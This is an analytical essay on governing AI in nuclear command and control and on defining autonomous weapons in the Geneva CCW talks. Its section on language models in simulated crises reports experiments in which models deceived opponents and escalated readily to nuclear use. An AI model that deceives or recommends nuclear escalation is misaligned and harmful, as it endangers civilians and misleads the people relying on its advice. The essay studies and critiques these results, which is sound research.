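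The word "executing" extends this promise to the steps after the order, and "informing" extends it to the warnings and advice before the order. But the wording only limits AI advice and doesn't ban it, because the three governments promised only that people would stay in control and involved. An analyst who glances at a program's assessment before forwarding it is arguably involved.

The News International reported that in 2024 an American arms control official, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to make a similar statement. China did so that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their sentence omits "informing" and "executing". Read literally, it would let either country automate everything before and after the decision. The commitment appears in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, not in a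 treaty.

Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". This is broader than the Biden–Xi sentence but vaguer, because a state can call the human role decisive however much else it automates. The United States reported to the same conference that it would keep a human in the loop in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions, so the second Trump administration has, on paper, kept the 2022 position.

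All of these are political promises, which a government can drop without breaking any law. In 2023 the State Department's draft of a declaration on responsible military AI repeated the 2022 wording, but Kimball notes that the published version leaves it out. The principle returned in September 2024 in a statement at a conference on military AI in Seoul. Sixty countries signed it, including the United States, Britain and France but not China or Russia, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risks.

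American law goes a little further. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI must leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This is close to a ban on automatic execution, and it assumes that the president has made the decision. The provision sets no penalty for breaching the policy.

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have had more force. Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, introduced it in April 2023. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, without "meaningful human control". The bill therefore covered orders, execution and advice about targets, but not early warning. That Congress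 ended in January 2025 without passing it.

| Text | AI orders | Automatic execution | AI advice | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Humans keep control | Humans stay in control and involved | Humans stay in control and involved | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Humans keep control | Not covered | Not covered | Political promise |
| US defence act for 2025 | Assumes that the president decides | Requires positive human action | Not covered in the quoted principle | Statute declaring a policy |
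| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | No federal money | No federal money | No federal money for targeting without human control | Never became law |

None of the four texts forbids using an AI system to tell a leader that an attack is under way. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* adds that states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and that the main nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

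Meanwhile these governments are moving towards using more AI advice. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security policy group, reports that all five recognised nuclear powers are considering AI for functions that might directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told a congressional committee that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission because it could interpret vast amounts of data. A full ban on AI advice would require him to remove tools his staff already use, although his statement does not show how close those tools come to a launch decision.

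### Why nuclear powers opposed the UN resolution

The UN General Assembly first tried to deal with AI in nuclear command and control in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico drafted the resolution and told delegates that it would create no new mechanism and cost nothing, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Still, no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

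The First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament, approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Argentina and Burundi also voted against the text in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

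The wording of resolution 80/23 helps to explain why Washington, London and Paris opposed it, although they had themselves called for human control. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that contain AI. That covers the whole network, sensors included, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to inform other countries voluntarily about how they carry out those policies. That part of the text is close to what the states had already promised.

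Disagreements about disarmament probably mattered too. The Assembly presented human control as a temporary measure until states eliminate all nuclear weapons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, opens by defending the NPT as the foundation for disarmament.

The United States gave a blunter reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the US argued that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". This can't fully explain the nuclear vote. The companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, so they must have objected to something specific to the nuclear text.

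The transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) also records complaints from friendlier delegations. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but objected that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons specifically, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Egypt also voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in an attempt to win over nuclear states that "still elected to turn their back".

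The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. That October, India, which had abstained the year before, told the First Committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This is another endorsement of a ban on letting AI order a launch, but it does not mention the systems that inform the decision.

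### The false alarm of 1983

A Soviet false alarm shows why those systems matter. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

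The Soviet Union would have complied with a ban on AI ordering a launch that night, because the computer had no authority to launch anything and the decision belonged to the country's leaders. A ban on automatic execution would not have helped either, because the danger came entirely from the warning and nobody had given an order to execute.

Petrov's job was to help inform a decision, so the 2022 paper would require a human in that job if checking a missile warning counts as a critical action. The Biden–Xi sentence would let a government remove him and send the computer's alarm straight to its leaders, because they would still make the decision. Even the 2022 paper, though, requires only that a human be involved, so an officer who believed the screen and passed the alarm on would also have satisfied it.

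The episode also gives one reason not to ban AI advice completely. A modern classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort signals, might recognise reflected sunlight better than the Soviet computer did. The 1983 system did not use AI in today's sense, so a complete ban would have allowed it but forbidden a classifier that might have worked better. Switzerland made a related point at the UN, where it wanted the resolution to better explain how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

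### Perimeter and the meaning of a human decision

In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union put another system, Perimeter, into service so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand". Russia keeps the details secret, and the best-known accounts rely on the recollections of people who worked on the Soviet programme.

In those accounts, leaders switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system then looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shock waves, flashes and radiation, and checks whether it can still communicate with the high command. If it detects explosions and communication has failed, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can launch rockets that fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. The designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version,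 but the leadership did not adopt it.

If officers are in the bunker, Perimeter complies with a ban on AI orders because people make the last decision. It less clearly complies with a ban on automatic execution. The officers take a positive human action when they decide to launch the rockets, but if the broadcast then fires missiles without any action by the missile crews, the drafters would have to decide whether one human action is enough for the whole chain. Perimeter would violate a ban on AI advice if AI ran its sensors, because the sensors determine whether the officers receive authority and supply most of what the officers know about the war outside.

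A government that built the fully automatic version could still claim to respect human control. It could argue that its leaders made the decision when they switched the system on, and that everything afterwards only carried out their wishes. To close this gap, a treaty would have to go beyond "human control over the decision" by requiring a human decision after the attack has begun and specifying who may make it.

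Perimeter also shows a weakness in banning *AI*. A few sensors and fixed rules can automate retaliation without machine learning, and a country accused of violating the ban could reply that its system contains no AI. "No automated system" would be safer wording, and the drafters would not have to define AI.

### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the time when it reports an attack, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each time the system assesses its data, the chance that an attack is under way is one in a million. Suppose also that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 assessments made when there is no attack.

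In 100 million assessments there would be about 100 real attacks, of which the system would detect 99. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

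Better detection would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, which would be only about 9 per cent even if the system detected every attack. Cutting false alarms to one in a million would raise that share to roughly half.

The assumed chance of an attack matters even more. If leaders in a severe crisis put it at one in a thousand, the original system's alarm would be real about 99 per cent of the time, with no change to the equipment. If that estimate also came from an AI assessment, and the AI had misread an exercise as preparation for war, for example, a false alarm would look almost certainly real.

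A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons. If the initial chance of an attack is again one in a million, two independent alarms of the same quality would raise it to about 99.99 per cent. But if the same reflection triggers both sensors, or the same program processes the data from both, the second alarm may add almost no evidence.

In each of these cases, one person can decide and others can carry out the decision. The leader may still misread "99 per cent detection" as a 99 per cent chance of attack, or trust the computer under pressure, a tendency called automation bias. A ban on AI ordering a launch therefore does not reduce this risk.

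A full ban on AI advice would address this problem but would forbid too much, because the same classifier might also have lawful uses, such as tracking civilian rockets or warning of conventional missiles. Kimball points out that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which would make it even harder to decide where the ban applied.

Kimball proposes narrower rules that would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and bar planners from using AI-assisted software to choose nuclear targets, either before or during a war. Both rules name specific functions, so they are much easier to define than "shaping" a decision. Specialists with access could also inspect a physical connection. The sum suggests a similar rule, that every AI warning must be confirmed by a sensor whose data a different system processes.

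None of these rules would cover every way AI affects nuclear risk. Kimball also warns about AI that tracks other countries' missile launchers and submarines. A state that fears losing its forces in a surprise attack may be tempted to use them first, even if its own command system contains no AI.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several experiments have tested how language models act when put in charge of a country. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early one, which Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. They gave five models control of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each simulation began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable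 pattern in when it happened.

A newer experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash into simulated nuclear crises that ran to more than 300 turns. The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and deceived them, and each model had a recognisable style. All three readily used nuclear weapons, and Payne concluded that "the nuclear taboo is no impediment to nuclear escalation", according to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). The taboo is the strong moral and political inhibition that many scholars credit with preventing the use of nuclear weapons since 1945.

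These results are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The models were playing a game and may have treated it as one. Turns within a game also depend on each other, so more than 300 turns provide much less evidence than the same number of separate crises would. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones.

The set-up also affects the answers. Including nuclear strikes in a list of actions may make a model more likely to choose one. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how leading models handle escalation, proliferation and arms control, cites research on how a prompt's format affects a model's answers and on how unreliably models choose from lists. Payne's games were all in English, so *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* investigates whether models might be more restrained in another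 language, because it carries different cultural associations with nuclear weapons. If users can reduce escalation by rewording instructions or changing the language, a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed.

Human players also escalate in war games, so the models need to be compared with people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues had national security experts and language models respond to the same kind of US–China crisis. They found that the models "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' answers.

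Payne's experiment bears most directly on a ban on AI giving launch orders, since the models acted as leaders, a role that no major nuclear power says it wants to give them. Policymakers can learn more from how much the models' answers vary. If changes in the scenario or the wording can alter a model's recommendation, testing it before deployment provides little assurance about its advice in a crisis that nobody foresaw. This is a reason for caution about AI advice, but it doesn't show that human advisers would do better without AI tools.

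### A cheap ban that outsiders cannot check

The case for a binding ban on AI launch orders is that the nuclear powers would give up almost nothing. They already say that people will decide, and leaders have little reason to give a computer their greatest power. A treaty would make it harder for a later government to drop the promise as quietly as the State Department dropped its wording in 2023. Military planners and contractors would know not to design a system that could order a launch. Governments' early compliance with the ban on blinding lasers is somewhat encouraging.

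However, some states would lose something under the ban, and those that would lose the most have the strongest motive to break it. A state that fears an attack on its leaders may see automatic retaliation as insurance, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. In 2019 two American specialists in deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need its own automated response system because faster weapons would leave a president too little time to decide.

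The main objection to a ban is that outsiders could not verify compliance. Launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and a lawful launch system is the same network as an automatic one, except that a person approves the order. The missiles and bunkers look identical in satellite images, and the difference may be a single software setting. Outsiders could detect the banned act, a launch decision made without a human, only once the missiles were in flight, and perhaps not even then.

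This reply is convincing about reassurance between rivals. If the United States suspects that Russia has automated its retaliation, a signed ban will not remove the suspicion, and verification would have to overcome both secrecy and the ease of changing software. But a ban can also restrain a government from within. Congress can question commanders in secret session and withhold money, which is why the form of the Block Nuclear Launch bill was sensible. Officers could refuse or report an unlawful instruction to automate a launch. These checks are much weaker in countries where the legislature does not control the armed forces.

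A ban that requires little of governments may also give false comfort, because they could present a treaty against AI launch orders as a solution while expanding AI in warning and targeting. The Petrov case and the false-alarm calculation suggest that much of the danger lies there. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", and wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems. Such reports would be hard to verify, but they would at least have to cover AI advice.

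Kimball also wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. A leader who does not have to respond within minutes has less need for software meant to speed up the decision, and more time to find out whether an alarm is false. The change would reduce the risk from a faulty AI warning without requiring anyone to define AI. It would be far more demanding than a ban on AI launch orders, because the nuclear powers would have to change how they plan to fight a nuclear war.

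## Autonomous weapons: defining a weapon by what it can do without a person

Unlike a ban on AI launch orders, a ban on autonomous weapons would concern many kinds of machines, from naval guns to small drones. Armies already own some of them, and others differ from ordinary weapons only in their software. Governments had to agree on which weapons they meant before they could discuss what to forbid.

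They have tried to do this in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the protocol on blinding lasers. The convention's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and handed the work to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. Its task was to draft "elements of an instrument", meaning the contents of a possible agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so any single government can block proposed wording.

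### The December 2025 text, word by word

The group developed its ideas in a "rolling text" that the chair revised after each round of talks. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated" set of parts, including at least one weapon. Together the parts "can identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes "in the execution of these tasks".

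"Functionally integrated" covers weapons whose parts are in different places. A radar on a hill, a computer in a truck and a drone in the air can make up one autonomous weapon if they work as one, and Mexico defended the phrase for that reason. Australia understood that the text would not cover programs that only supply information to such a weapon. The text also doesn't cover software that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders the attack. Critics regard this as a serious gap. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* mentions the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza as an example of what the text leaves out.

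The three verbs describe steps in an attack. Identifying a target means working out what an object is, for instance by recognising that a radio signal comes from an air-defence radar. Selecting it means choosing it from the objects within reach, and engaging it means attacking it.

The phrase "in the execution of these tasks" means that human involvement matters only while the weapon is carrying out those tasks. Every weapon involves people at some stage, since engineers write its software, officers choose where to send it and a soldier launches it. Subparagraph A explicitly treats a system as autonomous even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

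The description does not mention artificial intelligence (AI). A naval gun that follows fixed rules can meet it, while a drone that relies heavily on machine learning does not if a pilot picks every target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) also notes that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI. The drafters therefore avoid having to define AI, a problem that any ban on AI in a system like Perimeter would face.

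The group calls this a "characterization" rather than a definition, which lets governments accept the text for now and argue about a treaty's exact scope later.

### "Can", "to" and "designed to"

By the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the characterisation had become paragraph 25 of a draft report. On the first afternoon, the chair replaced "functionally integrated" with simpler language. His new version referred to components that "operate together to identify, select, and engage" a target, and omitted the word "can".

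Britain wanted it back. The next morning Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa all supported some version of "can", while Israel preferred "to", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September. (These transcripts are automatic and the UN does not treat them as official records. This one at first renders Israel's "to" as "two".)

The choice between "can" and "to" matters for weapons with more than one mode. Suppose a ship has a gun that can find and shoot down missiles by itself, but its crew always fires it by hand. "Can" covers the gun because of that ability. Under "to", the government that owns the ship could reply that the components operate together to help sailors aim, and that the automatic mode is incidental. Israel argued that "to" linked the components more clearly to the functions that characterise an autonomous weapon. Norway answered that the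 paragraph needed "can" to make sense as a whole, because subparagraph B includes weapons that someone uses without killing anybody. Those weapons belong in the class only if it is defined by what a weapon could do.

India had proposed the wording "designed to". Ireland called this another loophole, and Mexico warned that it would exclude a whole range of systems, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August. Experience with the blinding-laser protocol supports their objections, since a manufacturer can often pass a design test by describing its product carefully. The test would be even weaker for software, because an army can reprogram a drone long after it was designed.

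A capability test makes the designer's purpose irrelevant, but it doesn't specify when an inspector should judge what the weapon can do. Many armed drones already carry the camera, processor and steering that an autonomous attack requires, and lack only the program. If a drone "can" select targets whenever a download would enable it to, the definition may cover much of a modern arsenal. If the program has to be installed first, a government can avoid the definition by storing the program separately until a war begins.

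### Whether a weapon must also "identify"

The group had already changed the list of verbs twice. In November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, it provisionally agreed on wording for systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, when it joined all three verbs with "and".

With "and", the rules apply only to a weapon that does all three things by itself. A drone might show its operator each object it finds, have the operator label it "vehicle" or "not a vehicle", and then choose which vehicles to strike. Because a person did some of the identifying, the drone's owner could claim that it is not an autonomous weapon, even though the drone made the most important choice.

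Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group should have left "identify" out. In NATO practice, political leaders decide which kinds of target are permissible, analysts find and study candidates, and other staff check that each one is a lawful military objective. Just before the attack, someone confirms that the object in view is the one on the list. No weapon identifies its targets entirely by itself, because before launch people choose the category of target and build the profile that the weapon's sensors will match.

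Sari would use only "select and engage", and treat identification as part of selection. This would stop a government from escaping the rules by giving a person a token role in one function. He thinks joining the verbs with "or" would add little. If a machine identifies and attacks targets but people make every selection, it is only attacking targets that people chose in advance, and the draft already excluded such machines.

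His argument is persuasive, but the group doesn't seem to have followed it. On the last day of the session, the chair still described a system that determines which objects "to identify, select and engage".

### Whether it must be lethal

The group's mandate refers to lethal weapons, but the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies whether or not a weapon kills, because it protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. To address this mismatch, the December text kept "lethal" in the name of the weapons but added subparagraph B, under which a system still counts if someone can use it only to injure people or damage objects.

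Some governments wanted more emphasis on killing. South Korea suggested inserting "with lethal force" into the main sentence, and the chair did so on 31 August because several delegations would not accept the paragraph otherwise. Israel, Japan and Greece supported the chair. Panama objected that a civilian might lose a limb in an attack and survive, and asked whether the weapon would then fall outside the text. Belgium worried about leaving out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Norway, Canada, Belgium and Denmark preferred the shorter phrase "with force" or said they could accept it.

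Australia offered a reading that answers Panama's question, in which "with lethal force" means that the weapon must be *able* to kill. The rules would still apply if an army had used the weapon that day to disable an empty truck, or if a civilian it hit survived. They would exclude only machines that cannot deliver lethal force at all, such as one that jams radios. This reading resolves the dispute over "lethal" in the same way as the dispute over "can", because the word excludes far fewer cases when it describes an ability than when it describes a result.

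### Targets that a person has already chosen

A soldier can fire a modern anti-tank missile at a particular tank and take cover while the missile steers itself. Few governments want to call this "fire-and-forget" missile an autonomous weapon. The draft discussed in the last session therefore excluded a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". The exclusion does not apply if they only describe a set of potential targets or their characteristics.

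The word "group" caused trouble because it could mean three tanks that an officer has seen or every tank in a province. The Red Cross, Bangladesh and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each member. The chair replied that mentioning groups is unnecessary if people choose every target individually.

Norway understood the compromise to mean that a vehicle with a certain number plate would be a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" would be a specific group, because the tanks are together at one time and place, even if nobody has singled out each one. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, and merely being an enemy fighter would not make someone a member of one.

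Ireland argued that an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. If an officer identifies a convoy at noon, the same trucks will probably be there when a drone arrives ten minutes later, but a weapon that lies dormant for three days may activate when refugees are on the road. Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people had also determined the moment and circumstances of the attack, and the chair's revision of 31 August added "and the moment of engagement".

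This addition would have narrowed the exclusion and so widened the class of autonomous weapons. China objected that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that the operator of such a weapon cannot know when it will go off. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, which depend on the weather and the enemy, and suggested considering the anticipated circumstances instead. Israel thought the timing was irrelevant once a person had chosen the target.

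Singapore's wording seems the best of these. It does not require commanders to know the future, but an officer could hardly claim to have anticipated the circumstances of an attack days later in a crowded place.

### Paragraph 25 as the group adopted it

On 4 September the chair read the group's understanding of paragraph 25 into the record before the group adopted the text. The main verb was now "is capable of", slightly stronger wording than the supporters of "can" had asked for. According to the United Nations transcript, he said these words "govern the whole of what follows, including the manner of engagement". A system's main function and its designers' aim do not determine whether it falls within the paragraph. The group had considered proposals to use those tests but had not adopted them.

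"The manner of engagement" presumably refers to the use of force, in which case Australia's reading also prevailed. The chair added that people must have determined a "specific group of targets" themselves, and gave the example of a particular formation they had identified. If people name only a category and the weapon finds the objects in it, the weapon is still autonomous. His statement did not mention timing.

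The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

The chair summed up the test as what a system is capable of doing, but the exclusion makes it also depend on whether people have chosen a specific target for a particular attack. Suppose a crew locates a radar station and launches a munition at it. The exclusion takes the munition outside the characterisation for that attack. An identical munition launched to hunt for any hostile radar in a valley would fall inside. An inspector at the depot could establish what the munitions can do, but would need the mission records to know which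 of them the rules covered.

### The prohibitions apply mostly to use

The rules that accompany the characterisation depend even more on use. The December text would forbid the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It would also forbid using autonomous weapons to attack civilians or civilian objects, or when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires in the circumstances.

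Under these rules, a state may own a weapon that chooses its own targets. The rules cover the weapon because it has this ability, but someone breaches them by using it in a forbidden way. The same weapon may therefore be lawful in one place but not in another. For example, a munition that searches for radars might have predictable effects over the open sea but not over a city, where debris or a misidentified target could kill civilians.

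Under one provision, which would have applied much earlier, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep the minimum number necessary for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception similar to the one in the Mine Ban Treaty. On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations states already had, according to that day's transcript (United Nations, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the decision.

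According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The group names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Engineers could have tried to test a weapon for those last four qualities before anyone fielded it. Without these references, the rules rely more on what investigators can find out after an attack.

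Many of the remaining prohibitions repeat rules that already apply to all weapons, such as the ban on using indiscriminate ones. The main addition is the requirement of human judgement and control. Governments could agree on such a broad characterisation because an army whose weapons fall within it can keep them as long as it can show that people remain in control.

### Two American definitions

The US Department of Defense has had a definition of autonomous weapon systems since 2012. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, defines one as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This is close to what Sari recommends because it includes "can" and omits "identify" and "lethal".

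The directive switches from ability to intention when it defines *semi*-autonomous weapons. These are "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and they include fire-and-forget missiles. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that its commanders intend to use only against targets they select, arguably fits both definitions.

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The directive does not apply to mines. It is an internal policy, so a later secretary can change it.

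The HALO Act (S. 4697), a US Senate bill from June 2026, uses the words "identify, select, or engage". Because of the "or", a system that performs just one of these functions without a person would be covered, unless other parts of the bill narrow the wording. A weapon whose camera automatically identifies vehicles but which waits for a soldier to choose one and fire would be covered. So would a missile that homes in on a tank that a soldier has selected. Wording this broad may be sensible in a law that requires reports or human supervision, because few dangerous systems would escape it, but in an outright ban it would outlaw weapons that armies have used for decades.

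### Four weapons under three wordings

The table applies each wording to four weapons. The entries are interpretations, and a government could dispute several of them.

| Weapon | Geneva, paragraph 25 | Directive 3000.09 | "Identify, select, or engage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-triggered landmine | Probably outside, because it reacts to weight without identifying or selecting anything | Outside, because the directive does not apply to mines | Inside on a literal reading, because it attacks without an operator |
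| Ship's close-in defence gun with an automatic mode | Inside, even if the crew usually fires it by hand | Inside, but exempt from senior review if the crew supervises it for local defence | Inside |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Inside if it searches an area for radars; outside if people have chosen a specific radar | Autonomous if it searches; semi-autonomous if its users intend it only for a radar they have selected | Inside in both cases |
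| Drone that locks on after losing its link | Outside if the pilot had chosen the specific target; inside if the drone chooses one | Semi-autonomous if the pilot had chosen; autonomous if the drone chooses | Inside in both cases |

The landmine is the oldest of these weapons and the hardest to classify. It kills without any decision by a person at the time, which is what many people fear about autonomous weapons. But it doesn't distinguish between a soldier and a child, and China's remarks about passively activated weapons suggest that the country doesn't consider them autonomous. A newer mine that is triggered by the sound of a tank but not by cars would come much closer to identifying and selecting a target. The December text allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so a later treaty could exclude mines that other treaties already regulate.

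Missiles can approach a ship too quickly for sailors to approve each shot, so some navies use defence guns that can detect, track and fire by themselves. Czechia asked the group to avoid wording that would automatically include missile defences or similar systems that protect vehicles. On the chair's account of paragraph 25, many of these systems are included because the definition covers what a weapon "is capable of". Being included does not make them illegal, and a gun that fires only at missiles over open water should be able to meet the rules more easily than most autonomous weapons.

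Sari's example of a radar-seeking munition is the Israeli Harpy, which a crew can launch into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy circles, scans for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. It dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be. The weapon then finds the particular radar to destroy, which makes it autonomous under all three wordings.

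The drone is the case most open to abuse. Its pilot may mark a truck on a screen, then lose contact a few seconds before impact because of enemy jamming. The drone then finishes an attack that a person has chosen, much as a homing missile does. If it loses contact earlier and looks for a truck by itself, it has selected the target. The same drone may be able to do both, and investigators probably couldn't tell from the wreckage which it did. Sometimes the user, rather than the manufacturer, decides what a weapon may do. Sari notes that users of the SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, set their own policy on whether it may attack secondary targets.

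A single setting can therefore move a weapon across the line, which makes the broader "or" more attractive. The HALO Act's wording treats both versions of the drone the same way, so an inspector would not need to reconstruct the drone's last seconds. The drawback is that the wording also covers many weapons whose targets people choose.

### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross makes the most developed proposal for a new treaty in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025). The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. It would permit others under strict limits on the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the situations in which armies may use them.

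The ban on targeting people goes well beyond the prohibitions in the Geneva text. It would apply even to a drone that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. One argument for it is that a tank is usually a lawful target because of what it is, but a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, and no list of physical features reliably shows this. The Geneva negotiators' December text only recommended something similar, advising states to "restrict their use to military objects", which might or might not rule out targeting enemy soldiers.

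The Red Cross bases its limits on the view that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and that each strike is part of that attack. At activation, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful. A user can realistically judge this if the weapon will operate for an hour over a small stretch of desert, but not if it will operate for a week over a province.

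Sari objects that when a user activates the weapon, nobody knows which object it will attack. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the specific target, so that check has to be finished after activation, and in a weapon that selects its own targets, only the machine can do it. He argues that if people had to make every legal assessment before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the Red Cross does not want to rule them all out.

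The Red Cross could reply that tight limits make the weapon so unlikely to strike an unlawful target that the user's judgement is enough. If the only radars in an area belong to the enemy, it hardly matters which one the weapon strikes. This argument works for radars at sea but much less well for trucks in a town, and the Red Cross wants to draw the line roughly between those cases. It would still mean accepting a small risk that the weapon strikes the wrong target, with no person checking at the time.

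Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to Anews. The UN human rights office warns that without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

Russia thinks existing law is enough. At a meeting in September to prepare for the treaty's Review Conference, its delegate said he saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. He argued that autonomous weapons have considerable advantages for complying with humanitarian law, and that each state should decide how to control its own. The United States and Israel also reject binding rules, according to HeadTopics. Türkiye does not want the group's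 work to lead to a binding treaty either.

Campaigners don't dispute that the law of armed conflict already applies to these weapons, but it may not be enough, because armies don't all have the same written obligations. In its statement on 4 September, Türkiye said that words such as "must" in the group's report bind each state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. It also noted that it has never joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty that spells out the duty to verify targets. Even when armies have the same obligations, experts can disagree as deeply as Sari and the Red Cross do about what those obligations mean for a machine. Austria wants a treaty partly to prevent a "myriad of national approaches".

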